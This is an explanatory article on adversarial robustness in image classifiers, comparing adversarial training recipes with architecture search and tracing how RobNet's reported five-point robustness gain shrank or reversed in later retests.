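# Architecture search and adversarial training as ways to raise robust accuracy

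## Two ways to raise accuracy under attack, and how they are measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to a wrong class. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits that classified 99.2% of the unaltered test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack.

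Engineers can make a classifier more resistant to attack by changing how they train it, chiefly through adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. They can also change the network's operations, connections, depth and width, either by hand or with an automated search.

Both approaches need a limit on how much the attacker may change an image, called the perturbation budget and written ε, since an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different one. For an image x with correct class y, an attack succeeds if it finds a change δ such that the network misclassifies x + δ and no value in δ exceeds ε in absolute value. The second condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in δ. The usual budget for small images is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker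 may change every value in the image by up to 8 at once.

In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this budget for small images and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. They also assume that the attacker knows the network completely. Changes this small should leave the picture's true class unchanged. Croce and colleagues call resistance to them "necessary but not sufficient", because a network can have it and still fail on a rotated or recoloured picture.

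Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack within the stated budget.

### The objective of adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small, the loss L being a number that grows as the network's answer departs from the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the problem:

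$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worst point. In practice, at every update an attack alters the current batch of images, and the optimiser then takes an ordinary training step on the altered batch. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such a step is in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

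The architecture enters this formula through the loss L(θ, x, y), which compares y with the output of a network f with weights θ. The choice of f determines which functions the network can compute as θ varies. The training recipe is everything else: the form of the loss, the number and size of the attack steps, the number of epochs (passes through the training data), weight decay, augmentation, extra data, weight averaging and when training stops.

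Mądry and colleagues remark that for a fixed budget the value of the problem depends entirely on the architecture. This is true of the best attainable solution, but training reaches only an approximate one, and its quality also depends on the recipe. In their experiments, very small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving every image the same class, although the same networks classified accurately after standard training. Larger networks had lower adversarial loss. Since size has a visible effect, a gain can be credited to a network's layout only after ruling out that the network is merely bigger.

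### One attack step, and what it costs

The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget. A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction each pixel value must move to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest limit. For example, under a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient stays positive, steps of size 2 move it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. It stays at 108 unless the gradient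 changes sign.

PGD-k means k such steps. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of size 2. Each step needs a fresh gradient at a new point, so k steps take k forward and k backward passes, and updating the weights takes one more of each. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore estimates that a batch takes k + 1 times as much computation as in standard training, while *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds this to k times. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that seven-step training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one Titan X graphics card. It also presents a faster variant that uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. This variant repeats every batch several times in a row and reduces the number of epochs proportionally.

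Adversarial training requires extra computation only during training. The finished network classifies a picture as fast as it would after standard training, whereas changing the architecture can raise or lower the computation needed for every later use.

### TRADES

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

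$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and altered images, regardless of the correct class. This difference and its gradient are both zero when x′ equals x, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x.

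The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of 1/λ and attacked it with 20 PGD steps. As they raised the weight from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Because changing the weight alone moved robust accuracy by 24 points, a comparison of two architectures means little unless both are trained with the same weight.

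*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a finer estimate for TRADES. One update with ten attack steps takes about as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, while a standard update takes about as much as 3. The ratio is 9 rather than 11 because a backward pass that computes gradients for the pixels but not the weights takes about half the arithmetic of a full one.

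### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The same attacks serve to measure robustness once training is over. The weakest of the three in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step of the full size of the budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x, y)$$

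FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss rose linearly across the whole budget. Where the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point is a poor predictor of the loss at the edge of the budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the optimal perturbation. A good FGSM score can also be misleading. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images at large budgets, the networks learned to handle that narrow set of alterations but showed no resistance to PGD.

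PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it finds more adversarial examples than FGSM does. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The weights were the same each time, so the difference of about ten points between FGSM and PGD-20 is due to the attack alone.

Yet PGD has weaknesses of its own. Someone has to choose the step size, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero wherever the network is extremely confident, so that the attack stalls on images it could have altered successfully. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove both problems. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

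- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress slows;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from ratios of differences between the network's class scores, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant makes a network look more confident without changing its decisions. The second attack uses ratios, which this scaling does not affect. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

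Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and 48 had lower robust accuracy than their original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 0% under the second. Drops were much smaller with sound adversarial training. For example, a model by Mądry and colleagues with 87.1% clean accuracy fell from a reported robust accuracy of 47.0% to 44.0%.

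Each of these figures is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. Any error an attack finds is real, but the attack may miss errors that a better one would find. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Methods that prove robustness give lower bounds, often far below the true value. RobustBench therefore reports AutoAttack's figure, adds any lower figure from another attack, and excludes some kinds of model on which standard attacks are unreliable, such as those with random components. AutoAttack remains the usual measure, and Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as widely accepted and uses its scores for 98 CIFAR-10 models.

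### How architecture search works

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's operations and connections. *HERCULES*, a survey of the field (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), describes search methods by three components.

The search space is the set of networks that the method can propose. Some spaces describe a network layer by layer. Others describe only a cell, a small block of operations and the links between them, and the method builds the whole network by stacking copies of it. Using cells makes the space far smaller, but every candidate then shares the same overall skeleton.

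The search strategy determines which candidates to try. Evolutionary methods keep a population of networks, mutate the better ones and discard the worse. Gradient-based methods treat the choice between operations as a set of adjustable numbers and train those numbers alongside the weights. Reinforcement learning methods train a controller to propose networks, using the scores of its earlier proposals. Many searches also limit the parameter count, which determines storage, or the FLOPs (the arithmetic operations needed to process one image), which largely determine running cost.

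The performance estimate scores a candidate without training it in full. Adversarial training makes this part particularly hard. At the four days per network mentioned above, training a thousand candidates would occupy that graphics card for about eleven years. A common solution is the supernet, one large network that contains every candidate. Researchers train it once, then score each candidate using the weights from its part of the supernet. The score is approximate because the shared weights don't suit any candidate perfectly, and researchers usually retrain the best-scoring candidate from scratch.

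A search for robust architectures must also attack each candidate to estimate its robust accuracy, and the strongest attack is sometimes the wrong choice. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026), an evolutionary search that uses only standard training, scores candidates with FGSM. Valentim et al. concede that FGSM overstates the networks' robustness, but they use it because a stronger attack would probably push every candidate's robust accuracy close to zero, making it impossible to rank the candidates.

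### The common test bed

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore 100 images, and a small difference can be partly due to sampling error.

The usual baseline is a wide residual network. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train, and the wide version multiplies the number of channels in each layer. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the original width. Zhang and colleagues measured its clean accuracy at 95.3% after standard training and 85.5% after they trained it with the method of Mądry and colleagues. A loss of about this size is normal. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with that of the same network, or the closest available relative, after standard training,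 and found that the robust models were 7.6 points lower on average. The most robust model in his collection, a WRN-94-16, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy. The averages for all 98 models are 87.5% and 53.4%.

### Separating the two gains

Suppose that researchers train two networks with two recipes and measure the robust accuracy of all four results with the same attack and budget.

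| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline network** | a | b |
| **New network** | c | d |

An architecture gain is the difference in accuracy between two networks trained with the same recipe. The table gives two such gains, one in each column (c − a and d − b). A training gain is the difference between two recipes for the same network, so it is measured within a row, as b − a for the baseline and d − c for the new network. The same arithmetic applies if the columns stand for a weaker and a stronger form of adversarial training.

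The two architecture gains can differ, since a layout may help under one recipe and do nothing under the other. The difference between them, (d − b) − (c − a), measures how much the recipe changes the layout's benefit. The total improvement, d − a, combines the effects of architecture and recipe. If a paper compares a new network trained with a better recipe to an old network trained with an old recipe, readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

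Most of the literature on "robust architectures" falls in the right-hand column. Researchers design or find a network, train it adversarially, and compare it with a wide residual network trained the same way. RobNet, an early family of searched networks, became known for such a comparison. These comparisons estimate d − b, the relevant number for someone who already plans to use adversarial training and needs to choose a network.

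It leaves open whether a well-chosen network could replace adversarial training. Answering that requires comparing c with b, the new network after standard training with the old one after adversarial training, and few researchers have done so. Valentim and colleagues left adversarial training out of their search because, they argue, the focus on adversarially trained networks makes it hard to see what the architecture contributes by itself. But if strong attacks bring the accuracy of both networks after standard training (a and c) close to zero, as they expect, a difference between the two will show only under a weak attack such as FGSM, whose results are the least reliable guide to true robustness.

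## RobNet's five-point gain and what a later retest found

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) used an automated search to find a family of image classifiers they called RobNets. They gave RobNets and several widely used networks the same adversarial training, and reported that RobNets had robust accuracy about five percentage points higher, even with fewer parameters. Three years later, another team trained one of the RobNets and a wide residual network of similar size with a different recipe, and the wide residual network had higher robust accuracy.

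### The search

Guo and colleagues searched for a single cell to repeat throughout the network. It has two inputs, which are the outputs of the two cells before it, and four intermediate nodes. Each intermediate node can receive a connection from both inputs and from every earlier intermediate node, so the cell has 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 possible edges. A node adds up whatever arrives:

$$f^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\big(f^{(i)}\big), \qquad o^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k} \alpha_k^{(i,j)}\, o_k$$

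Here f⁽ʲ⁾ is the set of feature maps at node j. Feature maps are the grids of numbers that one stage of the network passes to the next. The switches α are 0 or 1 and determine which of three operations act on each edge: a 3×3 separable convolution, which filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels; the identity, which copies its input; and zero, which removes the edge. Cell searches usually allow one operation per edge. Guo and colleagues allowed the convolution and the identity together, so each edge has four possible states and the cell has 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, designs. These include cells like those of ResNet, the standard residual network, and DenseNet, a hand-designed network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

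Training that many networks separately was impractical, so the RobNet team trained a supernet, whose sub-networks share weights. For each batch of images, they switched off a random selection of operations, attacked the remaining sub-network with seven PGD steps and updated its weights on the altered images. Because the sub-network changed with every batch, the shared weights could not become specialised to one design. The team then drew 1,000 sub-networks at random, finetuned each with three more epochs of adversarial training and measured its accuracy under PGD. Most were close to the average of 50.3%, but many were far below it.

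Finetuning raised the scores considerably, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the compromise built into shared weights. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, used a very similar search space and found a more specific problem with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using averages collected during training, and in a supernet those averages mix many sub-networks. Each sub-network's measured accuracy was meaningless until Ning and colleagues recomputed the averages for it. They also report that three epochs of finetuning did not bring their sub-networks to the same level of accuracy.

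### Density, direct edges and feature flow

Guo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the 300 most robust and the 300 least robust of the 1,000 sub-networks, using the 28 switches to predict which group each belonged to. It classified 98.7% of the 600 correctly. This figure overstates how well the switches predict robustness, because the classifier was tested on the same networks it was fitted to, and the 400 in the middle, the hardest to tell apart, were left out. Nearly all the classifier's weights were positive, so adding almost any operation moved the prediction towards "robust".

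This result led them to define the density of an architecture as the number of connections present divided by the number possible:

$$D = \frac{|E_{\text{connected}}|}{|E|} = \frac{\sum_{i,j,k} \alpha_k^{(i,j)}}{|E|}$$

If the convolution and the identity on an edge count separately, a cell has 28 possible connections, so a cell with 21 of them has a density of 0.75. Robust accuracy rose with density across the sampled networks, and Guo and colleagues concluded that dense connections improve robustness.

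However, density is hard to separate from size, because a denser cell usually contains more convolutions, each of which adds parameters and arithmetic. In one of Ning and colleagues' supernets, designs ranged from 304 million to 1,344 million operations per image, and those with more operations tended to score better. Larger networks were already known to withstand attack better, and part of the correlation may reflect only that.

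The analysis of where to put convolutions partly controls for size. Guo and colleagues sampled 100 networks at each of three sizes: cells with fewer than 7 convolutions, with 8 to 10, and with more than 11, out of a maximum of 14. A direct edge joins a node to the next one in order, while a skip edge jumps over at least one node. At the small and medium sizes, robust accuracy rose with the share of convolutions on direct edges. At the large size they saw no clear relation, and they suspect that dense connections matter more there. For small networks, they recommend putting convolutions between neighbouring nodes.

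So far every cell in a network had the same design. Guo and colleagues next let each cell differ, which they call the cell-free setting. With L cells, the number of possible networks grows to about (10⁸)ᴸ, so they needed a cheap way to discard poor candidates. They used the flow of solution procedure (FSP) matrix, which summarises how a cell transforms its input. For cell l, with feature maps of height h and width w,

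$$G_l(x;\theta) = \sum_{s=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{w} \frac{F^{\text{in}}_{l,s,t}(x;\theta) \times F^{\text{out}}_{l,s,t}(x;\theta)}{h \times w}$$

Each entry of the matrix pairs one input channel with one output channel, multiplies their values at every position and averages the products. The FSP distance compares the matrix for a clean image x with the matrix for its attacked version x′, averaged over N images:

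$$L_l^{\text{FSP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \big\| G_l(x;\theta) - G_l(x';\theta) \big\|_2^2$$

A large distance means the attack has substantially changed what the cell does. Among 50 sampled networks, the distance in the deeper cells rose with the gap between clean and robust accuracy.

A small gap between clean and robust accuracy does not by itself mean high robust accuracy. A network with 85% clean and 55% robust accuracy is more robust than one with 60% and 45%, even though its gap is 30 points rather than 15. Guo and colleagues also measured these 50 networks without finetuning. If their supernet had the batch normalisation problem that Ning and colleagues describe, the problem would have affected these measurements.

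They then used the three findings to choose the networks. Among those with a repeated cell, they considered only networks with a density of at least 0.5 and more than half of their convolutions on direct edges. They finetuned 50 at each of three sizes and kept the most robust at each size: RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large. For RobNet-free, they sampled 300 networks without a repeated cell, rejected those with an average FSP distance above 0.006 in the last ten cells, finetuned the remaining 68 and kept the best. A fifth network, RobNet-large-v2, is RobNet-large with enough extra channels and cells to bring it to about the size of WRN-28-10.

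### The results on CIFAR-10

For the final comparison, Guo and colleagues trained every network for 200 epochs with the method of Mądry and colleagues, using seven PGD steps of size 2/255. They attacked every network with the usual perturbation budget.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.38% | 45.60% | 45.10% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.43% | 47.10% | 46.90% |
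| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.72% | 47.93% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-small | 4.41 | 78.05% | 48.32% | 48.07% |
| RobNet-medium | 5.66 | 78.33% | 49.13% | 48.96% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.57% | 49.44% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.42 | 85.69% | 50.53% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.79% | 52.74% | 52.57% |

The five-point claim comes from RobNet-free's 5.1-point lead over DenseNet-121 under PGD-100. The two are well matched, with nearly the same clean accuracy, and RobNet-free is smaller. Only RobNet-free has a lead this large. RobNet-small, RobNet-medium and RobNet-large lead DenseNet-121 by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and their clean accuracy is more than four points lower.

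RobNet-free has 5.7 points higher robust accuracy than WRN-28-10, with less than a sixth of the parameters. Its clean accuracy is 3.6 points lower, which means about 360 more errors on the unaltered test images. RobNet-large-v2 recovers most of that loss, but it is nearly as large as WRN-28-10 and its robust accuracy is only 3.4 points higher.

A network with fewer parameters does not necessarily need less computation, either. RobNet-free has half as many parameters as ResNet-18, so it takes less storage, but it needs about 40% more operations per image. Ning and colleagues count 1,560 million for RobNet-free and 1,110 million for ResNet-18.

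AutoAttack did not exist when Guo and colleagues first released their results, but they tested stronger attacks than PGD-100. RobNet-free kept its lead of about five points with up to 1,000 PGD steps, and steps beyond 500 had little further effect. The researchers also trained a second copy of each network, generated altered images using the copy and tested the original on them. RobNet-free classified 63.2% of those images correctly, DenseNet-121 59.3% and WRN-28-10 55.7%. All three networks did better on these images than against a direct attack. Doing worse on them would have suggested that a network was obstructing the attacker's gradients without being robust.

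### Other datasets and feature denoising

Guo and colleagues searched for architectures only on CIFAR-10. They then trained the resulting designs from scratch on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), and measured accuracy under the PGD-100 attack.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | RobNet-large | RobNet-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 46.08% | 47.23% | 51.26% | 55.59% |
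| CIFAR-100 | 22.01% | 22.38% | 23.19% | 23.87% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.96% | 19.12% | 19.90% | 20.87% |

RobNet-free is ahead of ResNet-50 by 8.4 points on SVHN, 7.2 on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Lower accuracy on the harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, leaves less room for a difference, but the relative gain also shrinks. RobNet-free classifies 16% more attacked images correctly than ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but only 7% more on CIFAR-100. The comparison also leaves out DenseNet-121 and WRN-28-10, the two strongest hand-made networks on CIFAR-10.

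Ning and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own training recipe. RobNet-free reached 56.9% accuracy under PGD-100 on SVHN, compared with 48.8% for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 30.8% and 29.7%. The large gain on SVHN and the small one on CIFAR-100 therefore don't depend on one team's training. MobileNet-V2, a hand-designed network with 2.3 million parameters, reached 53.9% on SVHN, so ResNet-18 is a weak baseline there.

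Guo and colleagues also combined RobNet-large with feature denoising, which adds blocks to a network to filter its feature maps. The blocks raised robust accuracy by about 0.7 points for both networks tested, from 45.10% to 45.82% for ResNet-18 and from 49.24% to 49.97% for RobNet-large. They conclude that RobNet makes better use of denoising, but this holds only for clean accuracy, which rose by 5.5 points for RobNet-large and 0.4 for ResNet-18. Since the denoising blocks are part of the network, the experiment combines two architectural changes and does not show how RobNet responds to better training.

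### The retest under TRADES

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, compared RobNet-large-v2 with WRN-28-10 as part of introducing their own RobustResNets. They trained each network three times with TRADES, using a weight of 6 on the robustness term, ten PGD steps and 100 epochs. The two are close in size: RobNet-large-v2 has 33.3 million parameters and needs 5.1 billion operations per image, and WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million and needs 5.2 billion. (Ning and colleagues give twice that number of operations for RobNet-large-v2, probably because they count each multiplication and addition separately.)

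| Dataset and measure | WRN-28-10 | RobNet-large-v2 | RobNet's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 84.62% | 84.57% | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 55.90% | 52.79% | −3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, CW-40 | 53.15% | 48.94% | −4.21 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 51.66% | 47.48% | −4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 29.91% | 29.23% | −0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 25.26% | 23.69% | −1.57 |

CW-40 is a 40-step attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across the three runs was at most about 0.3 points, far smaller than the deficits under attack. Clean accuracy was nearly equal, so RobNet-large-v2 did not trade robustness for better accuracy on ordinary images.

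### Why the lead reversed

The switch to AutoAttack cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams used PGD-20 with the same budget:

| PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 | Guo and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 47.10% | 55.90% | +8.80 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 50.53% | 52.79% | +2.26 |
| **Architecture gain** | **+3.43** | **−3.11** | |

RobNet-large-v2 already trailed WRN-28-10 by 3.1 points under PGD-20, and the deficit grew to 4.2 under AutoAttack. The new training recipe raised WRN-28-10 by 8.8 points but RobNet-large-v2 by only 2.3, a 6.5-point swing that turned RobNet's lead into a deficit. WRN-28-10's gain from better training was more than two and a half times RobNet-large-v2's original lead.

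TRADES explains less than half of that gain. Huang and colleagues also trained WRN-28-10 with the plain loss of Mądry and colleagues, keeping the rest of their own recipe, and it reached 52.44% under PGD-20, 5.3 points above the figure in the original comparison. Changing the loss to TRADES added the other 3.5. They did not report RobNet-large-v2 with the plain loss, so it is unknown whether RobNet would still have led if both networks had been trained with that loss and the rest of the new recipe.

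The length of training may be part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150 and stopped at 200. Huang and colleagues cut it at epochs 75 and 90 and stopped at 100, so their networks trained for 25 epochs after the first cut, compared with 100 for Guo and colleagues. Long training at a low learning rate often causes robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. A network as large as WRN-28-10 could easily have lost several points this way. Ning and colleagues stopped only ten epochs after their first cut, and their ResNet-18 reached 51.5% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 45.1% in the original study. They also changed the weight decay and smoothed the training labels, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference, and neither team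 tested it separately.

Guo and colleagues' original comparison was fair in that they trained every network with the same recipe. WRN-28-10's clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD-20 were also normal for the method at the time, both within about a point of what Mądry and colleagues had reported for their own wide residual network. But the recipe left WRN-28-10 far below what it could achieve, and the architecture gain depended on that shortfall.

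The reason RobNet-large-v2 gained so little from the new recipe is less clear. Enlarging a network found at a smaller size may not preserve its advantage. RobNet-large-v2 has nearly five times the parameters of RobNet-large, yet in the original study it was only one point more robust under PGD-100. Ning and colleagues give a similar example from their own search. At a width of 24 channels, one design scored 59.4% and another 57.2% on the average of clean and robust accuracy, but at 64 channels the first scored 63.6% and the second 64.8%. These are supernet estimates, not results from full training, but they suggest that the best design at one width need not be the best at another.

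The new recipe might also suit wide residual networks better, since researchers developed most such settings on them. But it doesn't seem to put every searched network at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues enlarged two other searched designs, AdvRush and RACL, to a similar size. In the same retest, AdvRush finished 1.2 points above WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack, and RACL finished 0.3 points below it.

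### What the retest leaves open about RobNet-free

The retest covers one RobNet, in another team's implementation and with settings that nobody tuned for it. Its parameter count is within about 0.1 million of the original, so a gross error in rebuilding the network is unlikely, but smaller differences could remain. The result also lacks a second confirmation. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) again lists RobNet-large-v2 as a baseline, but its figures for AdvRush match those of Huang and colleagues to the last decimal place, including the standard deviations, so it seems to reuse the earlier results. Guo and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. According to the entry for *When NAS Meets Robustness* in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the RobNet code was last changed in October 2020, about two years before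 the retest.

Huang and colleagues did not test RobNet-free, the network behind the five-point claim. RobNet-free came from a different search, which did not build the network from a repeated cell, and nobody had enlarged it afterwards. The failure of RobNet-large-v2 is therefore weak evidence about RobNet-free.

In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) compared RobNet-free with a range of other networks after identical adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, RobNet-free had 48.56% accuracy, DenseNet-121 47.46% and ResNet-18 43.22%. RobNet-free led DenseNet-121 by 1.1 points under AutoAttack and by 1.2 under PGD-100, compared with the 5.1 points that Guo and colleagues had found under PGD-100. Because the lead had already shrunk under PGD-100, the switch to AutoAttack is again not the main cause of the smaller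 lead.

Mok and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, provide one more comparison, from a supplementary experiment with a weight decay of 0.0005. Weight decay is a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. All three teams report PGD-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Source | ResNet-18 | DenseNet | RobNet-free | Lead over DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 45.60% | 47.93% | 52.74% | +4.81 |
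| Ou and colleagues | 45.86% | 50.49% | 52.09% | +1.60 |
| Mok and colleagues | 47.06% | 51.15% | 50.38% | −0.77 |

RobNet-free beats ResNet-18 each time, by 3.3 to 7.1 points, so its advantage over that network looks real. Its advantage over DenseNet holds up much less well. In the later experiments, DenseNet gained about three points and RobNet-free gained nothing. RobNet-free's deficit of 0.8 points is too small to show that DenseNet is better, but a five-point lead that comes from the architecture should not disappear when the training settings change.

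Neither later comparison includes a wide residual network, so it remains unknown how RobNet-free would compare with a well-trained WRN-28-10. Ou and colleagues do include P-DARTS, a network found by searching only for accuracy on unaltered images. After the same adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.52%, 0.04 points lower than RobNet-free's.

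## Networks searched without adversarial training

P-DARTS matched RobNet-free without a search for robustness, but only after adversarial training. A more ambitious idea is to find a network whose structure alone makes it robust, so that it needs no training on altered images.

A network that was robust without adversarial training could avoid the loss of clean accuracy and the extra computation that come with such training. The source of its robustness would also be easier to identify. Guo and colleagues trained their whole supernet adversarially before they chose the RobNets, and Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) object in *On Adversarial Robustness* that this hides the architecture's own contribution. There is some reason to expect architecture to matter, since an attacker who knows the network computes gradients through its operations and connections, and a different layout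 produces different gradients.

### Searched and hand-made networks after standard training

Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked five hand-made networks and several searched ones, none of them adversarially trained. The searched networks came from methods including DARTS, the gradient-based method from which P-DARTS and PC-DARTS descend, and NSGA-Net, an evolutionary method that balances accuracy against FLOPs. None of the searches had optimized for robustness. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers-102, which has 8,189 photographs of flowers in 102 classes. The PGD attack used ten steps of 2/255 within the usual budget.

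These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | Harmonic robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% | 38.53 |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% | 41.06 |
| DARTS | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% | 13.21 |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 60.55% | 9.84% | 17.87 |
| NSGA-Net | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% | 19.92 |

DARTS is 6 points more accurate than ResNet-18 under FGSM but 17 points less accurate under PGD. NSGA-Net has the highest accuracy under FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD is less than half of ResNet-18's.

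The last column is a measure that Devaguptapu and colleagues introduced to combine clean accuracy C and accuracy under attack A:

$$\text{HRS} = \frac{2\,C A}{C + A}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low when either number is low. DARTS's two accuracies average 52 and ResNet-18's average 59, but their harmonic means are 13 and 39. A second version multiplies the harmonic mean by the parameter count of a baseline network from the same family and divides it by the parameter count of the network being scored, so a network twice as large needs twice the harmonic mean to get the same result.

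Neither version can correct for a poor attack. Devaguptapu and colleagues use PGD for A. If they used FGSM instead, DARTS would score 73 and ResNet-18 would score 67, which would reverse the ranking.

On CIFAR-100, too, searched networks did better under FGSM and hand-made ones under PGD. On Flowers-102, DARTS kept 19.3% accuracy under PGD, more than four of the five hand-made networks. The exception was VGG-16, an older design without skip connections, which kept 27.6%. These results don't fully fit the conclusion of Devaguptapu and colleagues that hand-made networks resist PGD better on every dataset.

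Leaving out adversarial training also doesn't fully separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because the networks' training recipes still differ in other ways. Devaguptapu and colleagues used the designers' published weights for some networks and trained others from scratch until they reached the published accuracy. Searched networks often come with elaborate recipes. NSGA-Net's training, for instance, blanked out random squares of the images and, for the cell-based networks, also randomly dropped connections and added an auxiliary classifier.

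### An ensemble of random cells

Devaguptapu and colleagues then tested whether the DARTS search space or the search itself caused the poor PGD results. They built 20-cell networks from cells drawn at random from the space and trained them in the standard way. Over four runs, the random networks averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 9.8% for PC-DARTS, the best of the three searched designs.

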